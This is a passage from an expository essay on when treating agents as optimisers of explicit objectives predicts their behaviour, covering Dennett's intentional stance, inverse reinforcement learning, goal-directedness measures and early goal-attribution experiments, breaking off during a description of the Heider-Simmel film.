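# When treating agents as optimisers of explicit objectives predicts well, and when it fails

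## What it means to predict an agent by its goals

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do whatever would best serve those desires if its beliefs were true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the method, but people used it long before then. A parent who puts the biscuits on a high shelf expects the child to fetch a chair. A chess player facing a computer works out its best reply and prepares for that one. Economists, biologists and engineers often use a stricter version. They state the system's objective precisely enough to calculate with, and treat the system as an optimiser that picks whichever available action best serves the objective, given its beliefs.

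Predictions based on goals are often right but sometimes badly wrong. The child may be copying an older sister who fetched the chair yesterday, in which case the child will still climb it after the biscuits are moved to the floor. Whether a goal or a simpler explanation, such as imitation, better predicts what an agent does next is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

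*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances that an opponent might take towards a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical input through the circuits to the printed move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to try it. People mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, such as when a computer will not respond because it isn't plugged in.

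From the design stance, the opponent ignores the circuitry and uses the program's instructions to predict what it will do. This assumes that each part does its job, so the prediction holds as long as nothing breaks. A part can be as large as a routine that generates strategies or as small as a single transistor.

The intentional stance leaves out the program as well. The opponent assumes that the machine works and is well designed, then looks for the best move given the rules and goals of chess. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to follow from the design stance, so the intentional stance was a human player's best hope. It takes much less work than the design stance but is less reliable. In most positions the rules permit a great many moves, but only a handful are any good. The opponent often can't tell which of these the computer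 will play, but can rule out the rest with almost no effort.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the method into steps. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, which are roughly all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The observer then works out which desires it ought to have. For people these start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever the person believes is a means to them. Finally, the observer predicts the act that would further those desires given those beliefs. For the chess program, the beliefs cover the rules and the position of every piece, and the main desire is checkmate, with winning material and guarding the king as means to it. The same steps predict which way a mouse will go when it can see a cat waiting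 at one hole and cheese at another, and the observer doesn't need to know how the mouse was reared.

The word "ought" matters here because an observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as mistakes appear. The observer must also attribute beliefs and desires together. A program's strange move may reflect a strange goal or a threat it missed, and an observer can usually keep one attribution by changing the other. Dennett acknowledged this circularity. On his account, the attributions are constrained by the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection (or a programmer) has done a good job.

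The philosopher Stephen Stich challenged that last assumption. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, people first suspect missing information or an unusual goal, and doubt the agent's rationality only later. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) replied with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change. People naturally think that he is not yet good at sums. Hardly anyone concludes that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he means to keep the other two cents. Natural selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may do very well where other food is plentiful.

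Stich has the stronger argument here, because the two explanations of the boy's errors lead to different predictions. The errors should favour him if he is cheating, but go in both directions and grow with the size of the sum if he is bad at arithmetic. Dennett's own account allows for such cases. As the flaws accumulate, predictions that assume rationality become increasingly cumbersome, until the observer abandons them and returns to the design stance.

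### The lectern, and whether the patterns are real

Predicting behaviour from goals can seem to work for anything, because the observer chooses the beliefs and desires. Dennett raised this objection himself, using a lecture room's lectern as his example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, which is what the lectern does. If a correct prediction were enough to make something an agent, everything would count as one.

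Dennett answered that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern gives the observer no new predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose the belief and desire to fit. By contrast, assuming that the chess program wants to win lets its opponent make predictions that would otherwise be impractical.

That answer invites another objection, which Dennett credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. If the intentional stance is justified only where simpler methods fail, then whether something is an agent seems to depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians clever enough to predict people particle by particle would not need the stance. Dennett replied that such Martians might foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet miss that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have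 had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whoever is watching. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then succeeds is an objective matter.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) supplies a measure for this. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, each row running ten black, ten white and so on, so that the picture shows five black bars with some errors scattered over them. One could send the picture to somebody by listing all 900 dots, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. With few errors, the second message is much shorter. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the second message is no shorter than the first. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the item-by-item record. One can also check for a pattern by betting on the next dot, since anyone who has found a real pattern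 will beat chance, even while losing some bets. The lectern's desire fails the test because "it does not move" is shorter and predicts exactly as much.

In the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell switches on or off by a single rule that depends on its eight neighbours. These cells can in principle form a general-purpose computer that runs a chess program, though the pattern might need trillions of cells. Applying the rule to every cell would predict the grid without error, but would take an enormous amount of calculation. An observer who recognises the chess game can work out White's likely move in their head, at some risk of being wrong. Predicting the program's behaviour from the chess game is therefore useful even when the observer knows exactly how the grid works.

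Dennett conceded that two observers might find different patterns in the same person. Both could predict her well over the long run, dismissing their misses as noise, yet disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. There may be no deeper fact that settles which of them described her real beliefs. The real-patterns reply therefore answers the charge that any attribution is as good as any other, but several could still be equally good. Later mathematical work treats this as normal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals and beliefs as an optional way of describing a system that also has a mechanical description, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

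Comparing the two kinds of description need not rest on intuition. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function that it optimises. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the observed actions, and M_d is the corresponding figure for the device descriptions. Their test case was a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and occasionally slips. As a device, it follows a table that links its last move and the cell in front of it to its next move. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables.

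Suppose, for example, that the triangle is heading right and moves right ten more times across empty floor, towards a red balloon in its own row, with the other three balloons behind it. The agent side starts with a one-in-four probability that red is the goal, and the only other unknown is how often the triangle slips. This gives the ten moves a probability of about 1/44. On the device side, the unknown is which of four moves goes with "last moved right, floor empty", and the probability is 1/286. The odds are 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the triangle instead circles the room, turning only when it meets a wall, the odds will favour a device after enough laps, because no balloon accounts for the turns. Each probability is a product of forecasts made one move ahead, so a description scores well by predicting each next move accurately.

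By the same reasoning, Orseau and colleagues class a falling stone as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their most telling case is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go at a high level without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning can be stated in one short sentence. A system can therefore be very predictable as an optimiser without working through its options one by one.

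### What an explicit objective adds

Everyday talk of goals is loose. An observer may say that a chess program wants to win, likes to attack and hates to lose its queen. Whether the program then gives up its queen for an attack or keeps it, the observer says afterwards that it cared more about whichever it chose. The observer never specified in advance how much the program values attacking relative to keeping its queen.

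An explicit objective fixes it. In the standard form, the agent chooses the action a that makes the sum

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

as large as possible. Here o runs over the possible outcomes, P is how likely the agent takes each outcome to be if it does a, and U is the value that the objective places on it. Let U be 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. The queen now has no value of its own, and the program should part with it whenever doing so raises the expected score. It should also prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, worth 0.6, to a certain draw, worth 0.5. These commitments extend to positions that neither the program nor the observer has ever met.

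Now let U be the total value of the pieces left after the next exchange, counting nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. In ordinary positions the two objectives recommend many of the same captures. They differ when an opponent offers a queen as bait, because a player maximising U takes it and gets checkmated. Seeing how a player responds to one well-chosen sacrifice could therefore settle which objective it has, even after a thousand routine captures had provided little evidence.

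Stating U exactly helps only if the agent's beliefs and available actions are specified too. Otherwise, an observer can explain away each surprise by saying that the program must have misjudged the position. It is also easy to write an exact function that gives 1 to whatever the agent just did and 0 to everything else, which predicts no more than attributing a desire to the lectern does. This is a standing difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour which reward function an agent could be maximising.

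"Explicit" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an observer has written the objective down, that the agent represents the objective and uses that representation in choosing, or that a designer or training process set it. An objective can be explicit in one of these senses but not in another. For example, the designer of one chess program complained to Dennett about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but the program contained no explicit representation of that aim.

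*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several possible explanations for the remark. The program might construct the goal of bringing out the queen while it runs and reason from it, in which case the goal is represented. Alternatively, the programmer might have written an instruction to move the queen early, which the program carries out much as a rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it. The belief about queens would then be the programmer's. Or the program might have no queen rule at all. If it considers its weakest pieces first and rejects moves that are not aggressive enough, it will run through the pawns and knights too quickly in the opening and arrive at the queen. Its poor tactics in the centre might also let good opponents force the queen out.

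The observer's summary fits all of these programs, but they can behave differently in a new situation. The program that brings its queen out only under pressure will keep it back against a timid opponent. If another piece blocks the queen's usual route, a program that represents the goal can look for another route, but a program that only has an instruction to play a particular queen move cannot. An objective attribution is an observer's hypothesis that an agent optimises a particular objective, so it is explicit in the observer's sense by definition. Claims that the agent represents the objective, or that somebody trained it into the agent, need separate evidence.

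### Rival models and the standard of success

Attributing a goal to an agent can seem to explain its behaviour well simply because nobody has tested other explanations. Suppose a chess player opens every game by advancing the king's pawn. The player may have judged that this move gives the best chance of winning. The move could also be a habit, triggered by the situation regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Psychologists test for habits by making a reward unwanted and checking whether the trained action becomes less frequent. The player could instead be following a fixed rule, "with White, advance the king's pawn", or a looser rule of thumb, such as "take space in the centre", which usually serves the goal but ignores much of what the player could know. The player may also be imitating a champion or filling a role, like a grandmaster who plays simple openings, and bad moves later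 on, to give a beginner a suitable opponent in a lesson.

All of these players make the same first move, so telling them apart requires a change in circumstances. If they learn that a draw is enough to win the tournament, a player who cares about the prize may well switch to a quieter opening, while one who plays from habit keeps the usual one. The imitator changes openings when the champion does, and the grandmaster changes when the pupil goes home.

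Dennett used a comparison of this sort against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict animals' behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. In Dennett's example, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food, and the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. A law about bodily movements implies that the mouse will jab its nose into empty air, while a desire for food implies that it will take a fifth step. Dennett thought the fifth step obvious, but this was a thought experiment, and only trials can show how often real animals take the extra step.

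The rival descriptions can also overlap. A habit may have begun as a deliberate choice, and a person in a role pursues goals within it. The descriptions should therefore be compared on a particular stretch of behaviour. Attributing an objective succeeds if it predicts held-out behaviour better than its rivals do, without adjustment afterwards. Held-out behaviour is behaviour in situations that played no part in choosing the hypothesis, so testing on it rules out desires tailored to what the observer had already seen. The comparison with rivals matters because a goal that predicts no better than a simple rule, as with the thermostat, does not improve the prediction. The ban on adjustment rules out rescues of the kind that Dennett mocked in *Real Patterns*, where a defender insists that the agent did not believe the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates in foil.

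Accounts that predict behaviour from habits or roles must meet the same standards as those that use goals. A theorist who invents a new habit for every new response, or defines a role so loosely that it fits any behaviour, makes the same mistake as the interpreter who attributes goals to a lectern. The accounts must also be compared on the same question, at the same level of detail. Someone using the intentional stance cannot predict a trader's exact orders for the day, but may confidently predict that the trader will not buy utilities. Finally, whether a method succeeds depends on the range of situations in which it is used. We can predict from an alarm clock's design when it will ring under ordinary conditions, but not when it is filled with liquid helium.

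### How developers train a language model

Each of these rivals has some plausibility for language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because of how developers build them. The first stage is pretraining. A network with billions of adjustable numbers receives a stretch of text from web pages, books or computer code, and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual next token shrinks. An algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting network can continue almost any text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it.

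Developers then train the network to behave as an assistant. They show it sample conversations with good answers. They also have it write its own answers, which are scored by people or by a second model trained on people's judgements, and adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Further rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) use tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests.

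Someone who speaks of a language model's goal may mean its training objective, its assigned task or its persona. The training objective is the loss or reward that the developers used to adjust the network. The assigned task is what a user or developer instructs the model to do. The persona is the character the model presents, typically a helpful assistant. When a father asks a model to play chess against his six-year-old and win, winning is the assigned task. The training objective may have had nothing to do with chess, and the persona may be a character who would let a child take back a move.

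## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about an objective

Every behaviour maximises some function, because we can always define one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. A mouse that turns left on Monday, turns right on Tuesday and sits still on Wednesday maximises a function of this kind, but we cannot use that function to predict what the mouse will do on Thursday.

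An even simpler function, a reward that is always zero, also fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good and therefore optimal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues recall this old result in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). Their example of a broken thermostat, which always sets the room to 20° and so seems to have that temperature as its goal, raises the same problem as Dennett's lectern.

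Attributing an objective to an agent has content only if the observer restricts the possible objectives in advance. Orseau and colleagues allowed their triangle only four goals. Another common restriction is that the reward must depend on outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, rather than on movements.

Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has a goal only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior choices about the boundary between the system and its surroundings and about what counts as a meaningful goal. They call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong when the aim is prediction, because an observer can compare different choices by how well they predict new behaviour. They themselves suggest predictive power as one way to choose a frame.

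### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and looks for the reward function behind it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Ng and Russell posed the problem in this form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), hoping to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems optimise. Psychologists use the same inversion, called inverse planning, to model how people infer each other's goals. Economists use revealed-preference tests to check whether any consistent ordering fits a set of choices.

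Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit any given optimal policy. They suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible heuristic, but it does not guarantee finding the right reward function.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Further observation can remove some of the rest. If cheese and water always sit in the same corner, an observer can't tell which one the mouse wants, but moving the water would help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) notes that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Cao and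 colleagues also showed that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity.

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model. The simplest one is that the agent always acts optimally, but then a single slip refutes every hypothesis that the observer started with. Researchers therefore often use the Boltzmann rule, also known as noisy rationality:

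P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value the agent can expect from taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

When a chess player with β = 10 chooses between a move worth 0.6 points on average and a move worth 0.5, the player picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the second move is a blunder worth only 0.1, the player picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. Under this rule, mistakes become rarer as they lose more points, which is often true of people too. However, because the rule depends only on β multiplied by Q, choices alone cannot separate how much an agent wants something from how precisely it pursues it. A careless player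 who badly wants to win can choose exactly as a careful player who wants it less does.

The Boltzmann rule also tolerates many kinds of error in the observer's model, while the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves. But the rule treats people's mistakes as random, and people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose someone sincerely wants to save money but spends their whole salary every payday. After a year, an observer using the Boltzmann rule will conclude that the person prefers spending. The observer could add a bias towards immediate pleasure to the model, but would then have to infer both the person's wishes and their weaknesses from a single record of behaviour.

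### Separating wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens when the observer knows neither a person's reward function R nor the planner p that turns it into a policy π. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour when p(R) = π.

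Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows the person's policy π, and hence what the person would do in every situation in the environment. Even this knowledge doesn't rule out any reward function R, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her full house loses only if Bob has four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a big hand, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

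Both explanations are at least plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann also constructed three degenerate pairs that fit everything Alice ever does, but we learn nothing about her from them.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts as she does regardless |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds |
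| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst option |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these pairs, even if they seem contrived. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward function generates π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a line or two added. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π. Each of the three degenerate pairs can be produced by adding a line or two to a program for π, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

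A sensible account of Alice would have to be longer, because it would need to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how serious each one was, and π does not contain that information. It would also have to state the size of every bias, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples.

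Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any sensible pair describes an agent who is good at pursuing R as one who is equally bad at pursuing −R. The behaviour is identical, and the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Counting running time as well as program length does not solve the problem. Neither does penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function, since the first degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners.

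The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot supply them. Assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want excludes the reversed pairs. Assuming that Alice would act differently if she wanted something different excludes the first degenerate pair, and requiring rewards to depend on outcomes counts against the second. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. We might learn more about Alice by watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she is trying to get something and is reasonably good at it.

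This result is less of a problem for predicting Alice than for helping her. The observer in the proof can already predict everything she does, and the competing pairs differ on what would be good for her, which matters greatly to anyone building a machine to help her. But an observer who has seen only some of her hands still has to forecast the next one. "Alice wants to do whatever she does" doesn't help with that, but "Alice wants money" does. "Alice is trying to lose money but is terrible at it" would work equally well, because it leads to the same forecasts.

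### Scoring how well an objective predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an objective predicts an agent's decisions than random guessing does.

To calculate it, the observer first chooses an objective U. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, the observer then finds the most random policy that achieves that level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its objective and its competence. In the simplest case these policies follow the Boltzmann rule, with a different β for each level of success. The method adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular version of the field's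 methods. For a single decision, the score is

max over β of E[log P_β(action | situation) − log(1 / number of actions)]

where E is the average over what the agent actually does.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The Boltzmann rule gives the same probability when β is log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability that this model assigns to the mouse's moves is

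0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives log ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, the unit of information when using natural logarithms. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the model can predict every move with certainty, so the average log probability is 0 and the score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the calculation allows β to be negative and a strongly negative β predicts every move it makes. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely it is that the agent's success or failure was an accident. To fail every time, the mouse must respond to the cheese as reliably as one that always succeeds. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Neither score shows whether the mouse dislikes cheese and is good at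 avoiding it, or likes cheese and always fails to get it.

Doubling U doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out. An agent scores zero for any objective that it cannot affect. If the observer doesn't know the objective, they can search a class of objectives and take the highest score. But if the class includes objectives that depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves predictably can get the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the mouse's tailor-made reward from Monday to Wednesday. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model by objectives over the text it writes.

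They tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. With a single goal square, an agent following the optimal policy scored 37.8 for its true objective. Enlarging the goal to three squares reduced the score to 16.8, because an easier task can be done well in more ways, so doing it well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that objective. When they instead searched for the objective that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score for the larger goal was 33.6. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so an objective that rewarded only those squares fitted better than its true objective.

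The assumption about errors also matters. When an agent in CliffWorld acted at random a tenth of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true objective but 26.1 for the best objective the search found. This is probably because such an agent acts at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas under the Boltzmann rule serious mistakes are rare. The agent's behaviour was still quite predictable, but a different objective predicted it better than the true one.

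Orseau and colleagues' test of agents against devices is a forerunner of this measure. It assumes that an agent errs at a constant rate, and it compares goals with mechanical rules instead of with chance. The test can still identify an agent that moves inefficiently. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. But when the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another, a device was the better explanation if agents were assumed never to change goals. Allowing for changes of goal made an agent the better explanation by an enormous margin.

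When a triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the test gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. But assigning each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have predicted its path better than either the agent or the device description did. A comparison between two hypotheses can strongly favour one even when both predict poorly, so it helps to include random guessing as a baseline.

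### When the objective is known and prediction still fails

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. The observer knows the agent's utility function and has watched it act in an environment where the agent's model is accurate about the effects of its decisions. The observer must then predict what the agent will do after something in that environment changes.

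Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients well as possible. Patients fall into five groups of equal size, but nobody can see which group a patient belongs to.

| Group | Blood pressure | Well after A? | Well after B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | No | No |

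Treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so the system prefers B. If every patient also takes a second drug that raises low blood pressure, nothing changes for groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already high. But nobody has seen how groups 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is high, so the system may believe anything about those responses that is consistent with the old data.

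The system might believe that B would now work for everyone except group 2, and A only for group 4. It would then choose B, expecting a success rate of 80 per cent, against 20 per cent for A. Or it might believe that A would work for everyone except group 1, and B only for groups 1 and 4. It would then choose A, expecting 80 per cent, against 40 per cent for B. Both beliefs fit everything the system and the observer have seen.

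Bellot and colleagues worked out how far such disagreements can go. In the worst case for B, it fails for all three unobserved groups while A succeeds for all of them. B then works for 40 per cent of patients and A for 80 per cent, so B's advantage is −0.4. In the worst case for A, it fails for all three groups while B succeeds. A then works for 20 per cent of patients and B for everyone, so A's advantage is −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other has a positive advantage even in its worst case. Neither does, so the system could rationally choose either.

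Prediction is easier when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients had high blood pressure to begin with, and that B worked for 80 per cent of those patients and A for 30 per cent. Even if B failed for all the other patients and A worked for all of them, B would succeed for 72 per cent of patients overall and A for 37 per cent. The observer could then predict confidently that the system would choose B. Watching the agent in several different environments also narrows the range of beliefs it might hold.

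Other complications widen the range. If the observer and the agent know that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. The agent may also have learned to pursue a different notion of health from the one the observer measures. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who are well by the observer's measure are also well by the agent's, the guaranteed minimum advantages fall to −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If there is no known connection between the two notions, both minimums fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

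These are worst cases, and they include beliefs that no pharmacologist would take seriously. An observer who knows something about how the drugs work could narrow the possibilities a good deal, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the agent's past choices. The system may keep prescribing B, but the old data are not enough to be sure that it will.

### Whether goal-directedness can be objective

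Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and the result depends on how the modeller defines the goal, the agent and the environment. They direct much of their argument at MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, the grid contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one searching for it. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But the measure gives this mouse a score of zero. They acknowledge this, and reply that zero is also the highest score available in this grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it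 is not a problem for the measure, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, and a score of zero correctly records that.

A low score on the 2024 measure may also reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that keep failing. The researchers therefore tested their agent's abilities first, then changed its grid in ways that kept the task equally difficult. Low scores on the 2024 measure need the same kind of check.

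Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about what they call granularity is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. We also don't know whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. Any goal that fits the mouse's behaviour can be narrowed by adding a condition, and the narrower goal will fit as well. The CliffWorld results illustrate the problem, since a narrower goal there scored higher than the true one.

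MacDermott and colleagues also proved a theorem that strengthens this objection. If an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent must score at least as high for objectives about the intermediate state as for objectives about the outcome. So if the mouse can relieve its hunger only by reaching the cheese, it will score at least as high for the goal of reaching the cheese as for the goal of relieving its hunger, and we cannot tell from the score which of these it wants for its own sake.

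Many of these questions can still be answered. Offering a mouse a piece of white cheese would test whether it wants cheese or yellow things. If two goals lead to the same action in every situation the observer cares about, choosing between them makes no difference to the predictions. But predictions may fail in situations the observer did not anticipate, and the medical example shows how little past behaviour may reveal about those.

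Their other main objection involves two mice. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and both choose where to move at the same time. Each decision then depends on the other, creating a loop that the causal diagrams behind the 2024 measure do not permit. If the mice are competing, one that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the rival may be reasoning about it in the same way. Game theory can handle this in principle, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

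This is a serious practical limit, but the score still has meaning. If the second mouse behaves in a fixed way, the observer can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate the score as before. The loop also disappears if each mouse reacts to the other's previous move. The difficulty returns when the second mouse adapts, because a score obtained with one partner may poorly predict behaviour with another.

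Looking inside the agent might avoid some of these problems. Alice could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. Someone who could read her procedure would know her goal, provided they had correctly identified which part of it represented her chance of winning. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be read so easily. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the whole approach, since networks with very different weights can perform the same task, and a network's activity while it works may be more informative than its weights.

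Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the disagreement is smaller than their title suggests. The score depends on the chosen objective, variables and environment, but once those are fixed, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. Speed is also relative, yet two people on a train can agree on how fast it is passing a station. The measure cannot single out one goal as the agent's real one.

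### What theory can settle without an experiment

If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always turns left, the mouse scores the full 0.69 nats for wanting cheese. A habit of turning left would predict its behaviour equally well, but the score does not reflect this because it compares the objective only with random guessing. If the cheese instead appears on either side at random, a mouse that always turns left will find it half the time and score zero, while a mouse that follows the cheese will still score 0.69.

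Given a list of possible objectives and rival models, we can work out from theory alone which situations would make their predictions differ. We can also prove that no such situation exists, as when a planner and reward function are compared with their exact opposites. And we can show when even a correct objective leaves the next action open, as it did for the two treatments. But we have to move the cheese and observe real mice to find out whether they follow it, keep turning left or make the kinds of mistakes that the Boltzmann rule predicts.

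## Experiments on how infants and adults attribute goals

Psychologists have studied which movements make people see a goal in an agent's behaviour, and what they then expect to happen. In many of these experiments, the agent is a cartoon shape with no goals. The results can show how readily people attribute goals and how they reason when they do, but not whether such attributions are usually right.

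### A film of two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, used cardboard cut-outs to make a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. They showed the film twice to 34 female undergraduates and asked them to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described living things, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, a man plans to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

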